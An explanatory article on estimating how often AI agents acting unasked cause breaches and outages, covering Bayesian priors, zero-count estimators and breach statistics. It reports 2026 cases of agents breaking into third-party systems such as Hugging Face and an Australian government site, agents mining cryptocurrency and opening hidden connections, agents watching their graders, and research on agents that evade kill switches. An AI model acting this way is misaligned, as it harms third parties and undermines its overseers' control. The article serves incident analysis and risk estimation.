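# Estimating how often security and safety incidents are caused by AI systems acting on their own

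## What is being estimated and what counts as an AI acting on its own

Estimating how often AI systems cause security and safety incidents on their own is a young branch of incident analysis. The aim is to find the fraction of breaches (unauthorized access to a computer system) and failures, such as outages, in which an AI system acted without an instruction to do so. When a system has gone down or lost data, the cause is unknown and the logs are incomplete, investigators need a starting estimate of how likely each explanation is to decide which to investigate first.

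The problem came up in public in November 2026, when Microsoft's services failed, customers of several large US banks reported outages, and a communications fault led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to stop flights nationwide for nearly five hours, all within about a week. On 16 November the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed technology expert suspected "super intelligence". He offered no technical evidence, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026), and said in the same interview that he was 98% certain the failures were not cyberattacks. The headline of Lichtenberg's *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (2026) still presented the remark as an admission. Investigators and the companies gave other causes, which IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* lists as a router installation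 at the FAA, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft.

Mullin's idea had some basis, since AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer. But nobody in the exchange had an estimate of how often AI causes such failures, and without one we can't tell how much a week of strange outages should change anyone's mind.

### Base rates, priors and Bayes' rule

A base rate is how common a cause is in a group of past events. That group, called the reference class, is used to estimate how likely the cause is in a new event. "All data breaches last year" and "intrusions with thousands of requests a minute" are two different reference classes, and they will give very different base rates for AI involvement. A prior is the probability an investigator gives to an explanation before weighing the evidence in a particular case. Investigators usually start from a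 base rate and adjust it for what makes the victim unusual, such as running hundreds of AI agents.

Bayes' rule shows how to combine the prior with the evidence. In its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of its rival. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under the first explanation than under the second. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI agents acting unasked cause one breach in 1,000, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. The logs contain a pattern of requests that is 20 times more probable if an agent broke in unasked than if anything else happened. The posterior odds are then 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. With a prior probability of one in 50, the same pattern would give posterior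 odds of 20 to 49, a probability of about 29%.

The likelihood ratio also depends on which alternative explanation the investigator is considering. Very fast probing makes a human typing at a keyboard unlikely, but it does little to distinguish an agent acting unasked from one that a criminal has aimed at the victim. The attack on the AI company Perplexity in autumn 2026 peaked at more than 200 requests per second, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026), and a person had set the goal.

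### Four kinds of AI involvement

Here, an agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps after someone gives it a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a set of passwords. Agents can be involved in an incident in at least four ways.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-directed AI attack | A person chooses the target or purpose, and an AI carries out most of the steps | An operator sends agents after Perplexity's cloud credentials |
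| Agent mishap | By mistake or overreach, an agent harms the systems or data of the people it works for | A coding agent told to tidy up a project deletes its owner's live database (hypothetical) |
| Unsanctioned intrusion | In pursuit of its task, an agent breaks into a third party's system that nobody told it to attack | An agent researching health spending breaks into an Australian government website |
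| Self-directed attack | An AI attacks for an end nobody gave it, such as its own survival or control of resources | An AI robs a bank to gain influence (fictional) |

Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* describes the Australian case. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for public information ran into blocks, got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service anyway and accessed three other government systems. Nobody had asked it to break in, but this differs from a self-directed attack because the break-in served the research. Mullin's theory about the November outages, had it been true, would have made them a mishap, because he described programs that rewrite their own code and disrupt the older systems around them without any attack.

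Sorting real cases is harder than the table suggests, partly because the victim rarely has the facts needed to do it. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the victim sees the harmful actions and the network traffic, while the company that hosts the model has logs tied to a customer's account but can't see what the agent did outside its systems. When agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the break-in was attributed only once Hugging Face's investigation and OpenAI's were connected. *Who Owns This Agent?* classifies harm as intentional or unintentional, depending on whether the operator sought the damage. That suits a protocol for tracing accounts, but "unintentional" covers everything from a clumsy price-monitoring bot to an AI with its own aims.

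A description of the steps an agent took is not enough to tell whether a human directed the attack. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) reports a case in which an agent allegedly logged in, discovered a vulnerability and accessed personal data. A human-directed attack and an unsanctioned intrusion could both involve these same steps.

Some cases are hard to classify even when the facts are fairly clear. In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly instructed them never to stop or give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the benchmark, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Nobody told them to attack the site, so the episode counts as an unsanctioned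 intrusion, or at least an attempt at one. But ordering agents never to give up on an impossible task comes close to inviting such behaviour.

In an earlier borderline case, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model noticed agents attempting to mine cryptocurrency and open hidden network connections in December 2025, according to Hindustan Times. Nobody had asked for the mining, so it seems to have been the agents' own goal, but it is not an attack in the sense used here because it did not involve breaking into a third party's systems.

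Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes the "persistent agents" behind the intrusions of summer 2026 from "sovereign agents" that would seek their own survival free of human oversight. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) covered his study, and Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie cel mai mare pericol* summarises it in Romanian. Hayum thinks an agent could become sovereign because someone asks it to survive, because its task never ends, or because it concludes that surviving is the best way to do its job. If a person asked it to survive, the goal is not the agent's own, so an attack that follows is not strictly self-directed. An agent that protects itself to finish a task is harder to classify. "Unsanctioned intrusion" seems the better label while the task stands,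 but it no longer fits if the agent carries on after its operators have withdrawn the task.

Newspapers mostly use the word "rogue" for both unsanctioned intrusions and self-directed attacks, which makes any count of "rogue" incidents misleading. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported on unsanctioned actions in British government tests under a headline saying that agents "went 'rogue' again". Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* acknowledges that the word has become fuzzy and gives the working definition of Rowan Howard-Jones, who co-wrote a study of misbehaving agents on a Tencent platform: an agent acting outside the bounds of its task, often by using third-party sites. Many readers, however, will picture a machine with plans of its own. Suppose an analyst reviews 1,000 incidents and finds five unsanctioned intrusions and no self-directed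 attacks. If these are reported as five "rogue AI" cases, a reader may conclude that one incident in 200 involves an AI pursuing its own survival, when the data contain no such case. Conversely, someone who knows that no AI has been shown to attack for its own ends may dismiss "rogue AI" altogether and assume there were no intrusions either.

Broader labels produce much higher counts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reports of AI "loss of control", counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, or roughly 340 in total, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic disclosed four intrusion incidents between July and September. These figures are compatible because they count different things.

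### Share, rate and chance

Even for one kind of event, "how often does this happen?" can mean three different things. Two more terms help distinguish them. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from start to stop. Exposure is the number of opportunities for an event to occur, counted in years, runs or agent-hours.

The share of incidents is the fraction of all breaches or outages that are caused by an AI system acting on its own. The rate per run is the fraction of agents' attempts that end in such an incident. The chance of at least one such incident in a given period is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of independent runs in that period and p is the rate per run.

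In another invented example, agents complete 10 million runs in a year, one run in a million ends in an unsanctioned intrusion, and the world records 20,000 breaches from all causes. The rate per run is 0.0001%. The expected number of intrusions is ten, or 0.05% of all breaches. The chance of at least one intrusion in the year is above 99.99%. These figures all describe the same situation, so someone who wants to alarm or reassure people can pick whichever one suits.

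An investigator with an unexplained breach needs to know what share of breaches are caused by AI systems acting on their own, but news reports mostly give other figures. Live Science reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 evaluation runs, or about 8%. It would be a bad mistake to use 8% as the prior probability that an AI acting on its own caused the breach. The runs were tests of hacking ability, some of them misconfigured so that the agents could hardly reach the objective as intended, and the denominator contains no phishing emails, stolen laptops or ransomware gangs. The figure also depends on whether runs or actions are counted. Hindustan Times gives 19 actions for what appears to be the same evaluation, 17 of them by one model.

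The first confirmed case raises the probability of at least one case to 1 but barely changes the share. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which they aren't really. One faulty test set-up can cause many agents to act the same way at once. When cases cluster like this, the formula overstates the chance of seeing at least one for a given average rate.

### The record to December 2026

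Before July 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed an unsanctioned intrusion by an AI system. IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July and that OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Anthropic's four incidents followed, and then the Australian one in September. OpenAI has since said that its agents affected dozens of third parties by bypassing security controls "or otherwise causing problems", which covers more than break-ins. Digi24 reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have also disclosed attacks by their agents on real organisations during security tests. In the autumn, Howard-Jones and her colleagues caught Tencent agents probing protected systems at the mapping service Amap, but found no evidence that the agents got into private ones.

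The Australian break-in happened in June 2026, before the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI took almost three months to notify the government. So on 30 June 2026 the public count was zero, although at least one incident had already happened.

No self-directed attack has been confirmed as of early December 2026. OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in as a by-product of models trying to solve a security test. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the more worried experts in the field, told a summit in November that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure. But he explained the break-in the same way, saying the agents had orders to do well on an exam and went looking for the answers. Hayum treats sovereign agents as a threat to prepare for. The newest large cases in the news are proven or suspected to be human-directed. They include the Perplexity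 case and breaches of US government agencies, in which officials suspect China-linked hackers of using an AI tool called ARTEX, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*.

### The dispute over "autonomous"

Much of the public argument about these cases is over whether the agents acted autonomously. PBS News titled a 2026 piece *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. Perplexity described the attack on its servers as "One operator prompt, hundreds of self-directed tasks" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Attacker Bombards Perplexity with Thousands of Requests*). That description has some basis, since in one campaign a single worker agent created 276 follow-up tasks over 19.5 hours. But people describe the Perplexity attack and the one on the Australian website in much the same words, even though a person ordered the first and nobody ordered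 the second.

Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, objects to describing AI as acting on its own. He told Live Science that an agent's autonomy always begins with something a human gives it, whether a task, credentials, tools or access, and that much apparent autonomy is an agent filling gaps people left in their instructions. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers who disclaim any special knowledge of AI go further. They see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, and add that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

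On the other view, an AI acts on its own if it chooses to break in without being asked, wherever the goal came from. Howard-Jones gives an example in Mint: if she asks an agent to check her bank balance and forgets to supply her login details, the agent should not hack the bank. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* also warns against reading human motives into agents, but emphasises behaviour that no human operator seems to have specified in advance. In one of its examples, some agents in the Hugging Face episode set tripwires to observe whatever was grading them, knowing that this could end their own run. This suggests that they were not driven by a survival instinct, at least as individual agents.

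Degioanni is right about where the chain starts, but this doesn't help an investigator tell a criminal's agent from a research agent that strayed. It is equally probable in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is one. Whether a person picked the target does distinguish the two. Degioanni's view matters more for preventing the next case and deciding who pays. It is also a useful corrective in borderline cases, where an instruction like the one Trajectory Labs gave means the operator played a large part in what followed.

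*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how ordinary people divide responsibility, using five online studies with British and American participants. Everyone read a short fictional report about a user, an AI and the hacking of accounts at a bank (in four of the five studies the AI did the hacking), and then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses. They also rated blame, foreseeability, and how likely the outcome would have been without each party. In the second study, three groups of just over 50 people each read a different version, and the versions match three of the four kinds fairly closely.

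| Version of the story | Nearest kind | AI as cause | User as cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User tells the AI to get money by hacking the bank | Human-directed AI attack | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| User asks for money quickly; the AI chooses to hack | Unsanctioned intrusion | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | Self-directed attack | 78.1 | 48.0 |

People distinguished the ordered hack from the other versions, but their causal ratings did not differ significantly between an AI that chose only the means and one that also chose the end. Newspapers use "rogue" for both of those cases too, so the word may simply reflect how people think.

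The ratings also depended on who was in the story and in what role. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack, the human scored above 90, compared with 79.5 for the AI in the same position. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests lowered the user's score and left the AI's largely unchanged. When they split the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted, the user's causal rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0 in the version where the user hadn't asked for a hack, even though the user's actions were the same.

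These results matter for base rates because someone has to read each incident report and assign it to a category. If describing the software as two parts can halve the share of causation assigned to the user, a coder who goes by overall impression will produce counts that depend on how the reporter told the story. It is safer to have coders answer narrower questions: who picked the target, whose system was harmed, and whether the agent was still working on its task. The results don't measure how often incidents happen. The participants read invented stories that stated the facts, so they never had to work out who did what, and Carro and Lagnado caution that such self-reports may not match how people behave in real decisions.

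## Estimating a rate when no case has been recorded

Even careful coders will end up with a count of zero for some kinds of incident. On 30 June 2026 the public record contained no unsanctioned intrusions, and in early December it still contained no self-directed attacks. Dividing the number of cases by the number of opportunities gives an estimated rate of zero for both. An investigator who uses that rate as a prior can never change their mind, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. On 30 June that investigator would have had to rule out an AI as the cause of the Australian break-in, even with the agent's own logs as evidence.

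Industrial safety and surgery have had this problem for longer. *What to Do When Nothing Has Happened?* (2011), a paper on the safety of industrial plants, describes review meetings where analysts are told that an accident's rate is zero because the accident has never happened. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) examines published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient lost a limb or died because of an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

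### The rule of three

Those surgical figures come from a formula that Hanley, a Canadian statistician, and his co-author Lippman-Hand published in 1983. Let p be the chance that a single run ends in an intrusion. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them stay clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record becomes less likely as p rises, so we can look for the value of p at which it would have only a 5% chance:

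(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n runs produce no incidents, we can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/n. The approximation is good even for small samples. At n = 20 it gives 15%, and Eypasch and colleagues put the exact value at 14%.

If a hypothetical record of 100,000 agent runs contains no unsanctioned intrusions, the upper bound on the true rate is 3 in 100,000, or 0.003%. At any higher rate, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no intrusions in that many runs.

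Real tests are often much smaller than that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests in which researchers send a model harmful requests and count the harmful answers. Zero harmful answers to 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%. If a model's true rate is one in 1,000, a test with 313 prompts has a 73% chance of finding nothing, and reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. The largest of the eight test sets in the review had 2,100 prompts. By the same arithmetic, a 95% chance of catching a one-in-a-million behaviour would require about three million runs.

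The bound also applies only to the event as the analyst defined it. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), one rule required agents to check usage before refuelling. No agent broke the rule in the 181 runs where it applied, but in one of those runs the agent checked usage and then refuelled despite what the check showed. Similarly, 100,000 runs without a break-in could include any number in which an agent probed a site and failed to get in.

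### Laplace's rule, the Jeffreys prior and the Gamma-Poisson update

To get a best guess rather than an upper bound from a count of zero, we need a prior over p, meaning a view of which rates were plausible before the first run.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After k cases in n runs, the average value of p is then

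(k + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of cases in n runs. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains the rule in terms of "virtual" observations, as if the analyst had already seen two extra runs, one with a case and one without. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 1. It amounts to half a virtual case and half a virtual clean run, so the estimate becomes (k + 0.5)/(n + 1).

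Both formulas need separate trials to count. If exposure is continuous, as with years or agent-hours, analysts can use the Gamma-Poisson update instead. It treats cases as arriving at an unknown average rate λ per unit of exposure, so that the number of cases in T units follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. The prior over λ is a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b, and its density is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹e^(−bλ). The probability of k cases in T units is proportional to λᵏe^(−Tλ). Multiplying the two just adds the exponents, so the result is another gamma distribution with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b. Its mean is

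(a + k)/(b + T)

Using a Gamma(a, b) prior is equivalent to having already observed a cases in b units of exposure. Gamma(1, 0) is the counterpart of Laplace's prior, and Gamma(0.5, 0) is the Jeffreys prior for a rate. Someone who expected about one intrusion per million runs before seeing any data could use Gamma(1, 1,000,000).

Here are all of these methods on the invented record:

| Method | Formula with no cases | Rate after 100,000 clean runs |
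| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases divided by runs | 0/n | 0 |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 3/n | 3 in 100,000 |
| Laplace's rule | 1/(n + 2) | 1 in 100,002 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5/(n + 1) | 1 in 200,002 |
| Gamma(1, 0) | 1/T | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gamma(0.5, 0) | 0.5/T | 1 in 200,000 |
| Gamma(1, 1,000,000) | 1/(1,000,000 + T) | 1 in 1,100,000 |

The Laplace and Jeffreys priors are both meant to express ignorance, yet one estimate is twice the other. With a few dozen cases on record, the difference would be negligible. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that this sensitivity means an analysis of zero cases can't claim to be objective. They also point out that these priors put half their probability on rates above 50%, which almost nobody believes about a rare event. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the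 forum LessWrong, similarly argues that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events because it gives them a 50% chance at the first step. For agents, that would mean a 50% chance that the first run ends in a break-in. Zabell (1989) traces the long debate over the rule among philosophers and statisticians.

Winkler and colleagues recommend using existing knowledge. In their example, a dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and no serious reactions have occurred in 167 patients given a new dye. The rule of three puts the new dye's risk at no more than 1.8%, which is 12 times the old dye's risk. The analyst could instead start from a prior whose mean is the old dye's risk, with a 95% chance that the new dye's risk is below five times that. The estimate after the same 167 patients is then about 0.02%.

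### From a rate to a prior

The investigator has to convert a rate per run into a share of breaches before using it as a prior. Suppose again that agents complete 10 million runs in a year and that 20,000 breaches are recorded worldwide. The table below shows three of the estimates converted this way, and then updated on the earlier log pattern, which was 20 times more probable if an agent broke in unasked than otherwise.

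| Rate used | Expected intrusions | Share of breaches | Probability after the log pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule of three | 300 | 1.5% | 23% |
| Laplace's rule | 100 | 0.5% | 9% |
| Jeffreys prior | 50 | 0.25% | 5% |

It may seem cautious to use the upper bound, but I'd call it a mistake in this setting.

 

When no case has been recorded, both zero and the rule-of-three bound can be poor estimates of the rate. Winkler and colleagues show this with the case of Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them. She was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. A false-positive rate of zero would mean that Casey certainly had it. The rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000 gave a probability of 1.8%. Their best estimate of the false-positive rate, which drew on medical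 experts as well as the record, was 1 in 14,000, and that gave 5.3%. The supposedly conservative bound therefore made the illness look about a third as likely as their best estimate did. *The First Positive* (2000), an earlier paper on the same case, shows that changing the rate from 0 in 13,000 to 1 in 13,000 cuts the probability of illness from 100% to 4.9%.

If an investigator uses the upper bound to explain a breach, they will overstate the probability that an AI acting on its own caused it and understate the probability of other explanations, such as stolen passwords or criminals. The investigator should use the mean estimate in Bayes' rule and keep the upper bound for worst-case questions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several upper bounds compounds the pessimism.

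### What to count as exposure

So far the unit of exposure has been a run. Other choices can change the answer a great deal.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial, and Laplace's rule gives her a 2/3 chance of another decade without an earthquake. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%, for the same chance. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using that limit, so that the chance of no case in the next t years, after T years without one, is (1 + t/T)⁻¹.

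The Gamma-Poisson update with a Gamma(1, 0) prior gives the same formula. More generally, with a Gamma(a, 0) prior and no cases in T units of exposure, the chance of no case in the next t units is

(T/(T + t))ᵃ

This formula gives the same answer whether time is measured in years or months, but the answer can change a lot if the analyst uses agent activity instead of calendar time, because activity doesn't grow in proportion to elapsed time.

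Suppose three years have passed without a case and we want the chance of a first one in the next four months. In calendar years, T is 3 and t is 1/3. The chance of no case is 3/(3 + 1/3) = 0.9, so the chance of a first case is 10%.

Suppose that agent activity doubles every four months. Three years contain nine four-month periods, so if agents do one unit of work in the first period, they do 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 units over the three years and 512 in the next four months. The chance of no case in those four months is 511/1,023, so the chance of a first case is about 50%. With the Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5), the chance of no case is the square root of that fraction, about 0.71, and the chance of a first case is about 29%. The same prior gives about 5% when exposure is measured in calendar time.

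Davidson found the same effect when he estimated the chance that developers would build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human) by 2036. His central assumptions gave 4% when he defined trials by calendar year, 8% when he defined them by researchers' work and 15% when he defined them by computing power. The last two estimates are higher because he expected researcher numbers and computing power to grow quickly, which means more trials in the years ahead.

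For unsanctioned intrusions, activity seems the better measure, because an agent can only break into something while it is running. But a total of all runs can be badly misleading, because an agent that summarises emails has far fewer chances to break into something than one with hacking tools and an internet connection.

Runs of the same task may also not be independent, and counting them as if they were can make the upper bound too low. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* reports 456 runs, on 114 tasks, with no violation of one rule. The upper bound on the violation rate is 0.66% if every run is treated as independent, but 2.6% if only the tasks are. If the invented 100,000 runs came from 1,000 tasks that agents repeated 100 times each, and runs of the same task tended to have the same outcome, the bound would rise from 0.003% to about 0.3%.

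The estimates also depend on the start date. Early agents may have been too weak to break into anything, so their clean runs may be little evidence about current agents. Dropping the first two of the three years raises the calendar-time estimate from 10% to 25%, but raises the activity estimate only from 50% to 53%, because most of the activity took place in the last year. All of these formulas assume a constant chance per unit of exposure, which Davidson lists among the weaknesses of his method. If each new generation of agents is more able to break in or more likely to try, even the activity estimate will be too low.

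### Allowing for cases nobody saw

A count of zero might also mean that people missed the cases. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that someone notices a case, attributes it correctly and makes it public. A run then produces a publicly known case with probability pd rather than p. Solving (1 − pd)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of

3/(nd)

If only one case in ten would come to light, the bound for 100,000 clean runs rises from 0.003% to 0.03%. The forecast for publicly known cases also differs from the forecast for all cases. In the activity example, with a Gamma(1, 0) prior and d still at one in ten, the chance of a publicly known case in the next four months remains 50%, but the chance of any case, public or not, is 91%.

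Delays have a similar effect, and they matter more when activity is growing fast. If every case took three months to surface (the Australian one took nearly that long) and activity doubled every four months, about 40% of all activity to date would be too recent to have produced a public case. Estimating d for AI incidents is harder and requires evidence from outside the record of known cases.

### Choosing a reference class

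All these formulas require a count of cases in some class of events, and the choice of class can matter more than the choice of formula. The English logician John Venn recognized in the nineteenth century that a single event belongs to many classes with different frequencies. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the reference class problem.

Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to breach a website that holds the answers to an AI test. Suppose also that AI agents acting on their own cause one in 20 breaches of such sites, but only one in 10,000 breaches that involve stolen passwords (these numbers are invented). The breach belongs to both classes, so the prior probability that an agent caused it differs by a factor of 500 depending on which class is used.

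Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the reference class problem arises whether we define probability as frequency or treat it as a degree of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that calling the number a degree of belief doesn't help, because we still have to decide which facts about the world should constrain that belief.

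Reichenbach himself recommended using the narrowest class with adequate data. For the website, that would be stolen-password breaches of sites that hold AI test answers. Suppose an analyst finds ten of these with known causes, none caused by an AI acting unasked. The exact 95% upper bound is 26%, Laplace's rule gives 8% and the Jeffreys prior gives 5%, so the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Bringing the bound below 1% would take about 300 incidents with known causes, again with none caused by an AI acting unasked. If the analyst widens the class to get 300, most of them will be incidents at companies no agent had any reason to visit. Reichenbach accepted that if we have figures for two overlapping classes but none for the overlap, we can't draw a conclusion and should gather more data. That is sound advice for a researcher, but an investigator has to choose which logs to pull first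 before more data is available.

Another approach is to take a weighted average of the two classes' rates. With 90% of the weight on the stolen-password class and 10% on the test-answer class, the prior is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.51%. Nearly all of it comes from the test-answer class, so cutting that class's weight to 5% roughly halves the prior, to 0.26%. The method of averaging matters even more. Averaging the logarithms of the two rates with the original weights gives a prior of about 0.02%. An analyst with hundreds of solved incidents could check which weights and which average predicted best, but there are too few cases of AI acting on its own to do this.

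Davidson builds the prior from several reference classes. He uses each class to estimate the chance of success on the first trial, weights the estimates by how relevant the classes are, and then updates on the failures so far. In his most developed version, he keeps several priors and shifts weight away from those that gave the observed record a lower probability.

For the 100,000 clean runs, suppose three classes of comparable events suggest intrusion rates of one in 1,000, one in 100,000 and one in 10 million runs. Each class gets a third of the weight and a gamma prior with a = 1. The average rate before counting the clean runs is about one in 3,000. The chance of a clean record under each prior is b/(b + T), which is about 1%, 50% and 99%, respectively.

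| Prior rate | Weight before | Weight after 100,000 clean runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 in 10 million | 33% | 66% |

The average rate falls to about one in 560,000. The absence of recorded cases nearly rules out the prior with the highest rate, but it does much less to distinguish between the other two, whose rates differ by a factor of 100.

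A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of Davidson's method, calls the method useless because a "first trial" at building general intelligence has no clear meaning. That objection has some force for a decades-long research project, but much less for agents, which make separate attempts at tasks. The choice of reference classes is a bigger weakness. Davidson considers his own arguments from these classes fairly weak, and thinks others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Even so, his approach seems the best of these for a rate with no recorded cases, because it doesn't depend on one class being the right one and its weights are open to challenge. An estimate for a particular breach still has to account for the features of the victim, but should count them only once, either in the choice of class or as evidence.

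### What a first confirmed case changes

Suppose now that one of the 100,000 runs turns out to have ended in an intrusion.

| Method | No cases | One case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases divided by runs | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 95% upper bound | 3 in 100,000 | 4.7 in 100,000 |
| Laplace's rule | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5 in 100,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 |
| Gamma(1, 1,000,000) | 0.09 in 100,000 | 0.18 in 100,000 |

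The rule of three no longer applies once a case has been recorded. The upper bound of 4.7 in 100,000 comes from the same calculation with one case allowed, and the lower bound is now above zero, at about 0.05 in 100,000. In the Gamma-Poisson update, a first case multiplies the estimate by (a + 1)/a, so the estimate doubles when a is 1 and triples when a is 0.5. In the dye prior of Winkler and colleagues, a was only 0.042, so one reaction among the 167 patients would have raised their estimate about 25-fold.

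With the mix of three priors, one confirmed case raises the average rate from one in 560,000 to one in 100,000. The weight on the one-in-10-million prior drops from 66% to less than 4%, because a case in so few runs would be very unlikely at that rate. So a single confirmed case can be strong evidence against the view that such incidents almost never happen, even though the estimated share of breaches remains small.

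The estimate also depends on how the observation period was chosen. Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving out the first case if the period was chosen to start with it, since such a period was certain to contain a case. An analyst who began tracking intrusions because of the Hugging Face break-in, and starts the period there, should leave it out, but one who had fixed the period in advance should count it. In the activity example with a Gamma(1, 0) prior, counting one case raises the chance of another in the next four months from 50% to 75%.

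The count of self-directed attacks is still zero. The intrusions of 2026 don't belong in that count, but they are relevant to the prior, because an AI with its own aims would need the same ability to break in. Self-directed attacks are also likely to be harder to detect, because investigators would have to establish what the agent was trying to achieve as well as what it did.

Gamma(1, 0) and the Jeffreys prior have the further flaw of making a self-directed attack certain to happen eventually, because the chance of no case shrinks towards zero as future exposure grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers and two co-authors, 2023) discusses adjustments to Laplace's rule that bring its predictions closer to common sense. Davidson deals with the problem directly by giving 10% of his initial weight to the possibility that general intelligence can't be built. An analyst could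 likewise give 10% to the possibility that self-directed attacks by present-day systems are impossible, and the other 90% to Gamma(1, 1,000,000). After 100,000 clean runs, the weight on "impossible" would rise only from 10% to 11%, and the estimated rate if such attacks are possible would fall only from one in 1,000,000 to one in 1,100,000. Halving the original estimate would take a million clean runs.

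## The ordinary causes of breaches and outages

The widest reference class an investigator can use for an unexplained breach is all breaches, and for an unexplained outage it is all outages. These classes also have the most data.

### Who is behind breaches

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes the best-known annual count of security incidents. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, including over 22,000 breaches. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data demonstrably reached someone unauthorized, so an intruder who gets into a server without seeing anything confidential causes an incident but not a breach.

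Almost a hundred organisations, including forensic firms, police forces, law firms and cyber insurers, contribute cases to Verizon's dataset. Verizon adds its own investigations and publicly disclosed incidents. Most cases are therefore included because somebody hired an investigator, called the police, claimed on insurance or disclosed the incident publicly. The data also lean towards North America, which accounted for 12,371 incidents, compared with 8,245 from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to Computer Weekly.

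Outsiders account for 88% of the actors behind these breaches. Most are organized criminals, and most of the rest are state-affiliated groups, which appear in close to 15% of breaches. Insiders appear in 12%. Three-quarters of the insiders are ordinary users and 19% are system administrators. Many insiders simply made a mistake.

Verizon also sorts breaches by pattern, and miscellaneous errors make up 8%, down from 12% a year earlier and 25% the year before that. Part of the fall probably comes from how Verizon collects cases, since staff are unlikely to have become three times as careful in two years. This year the team gathered data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, and every extra ransomware case reduces the share of everything else.

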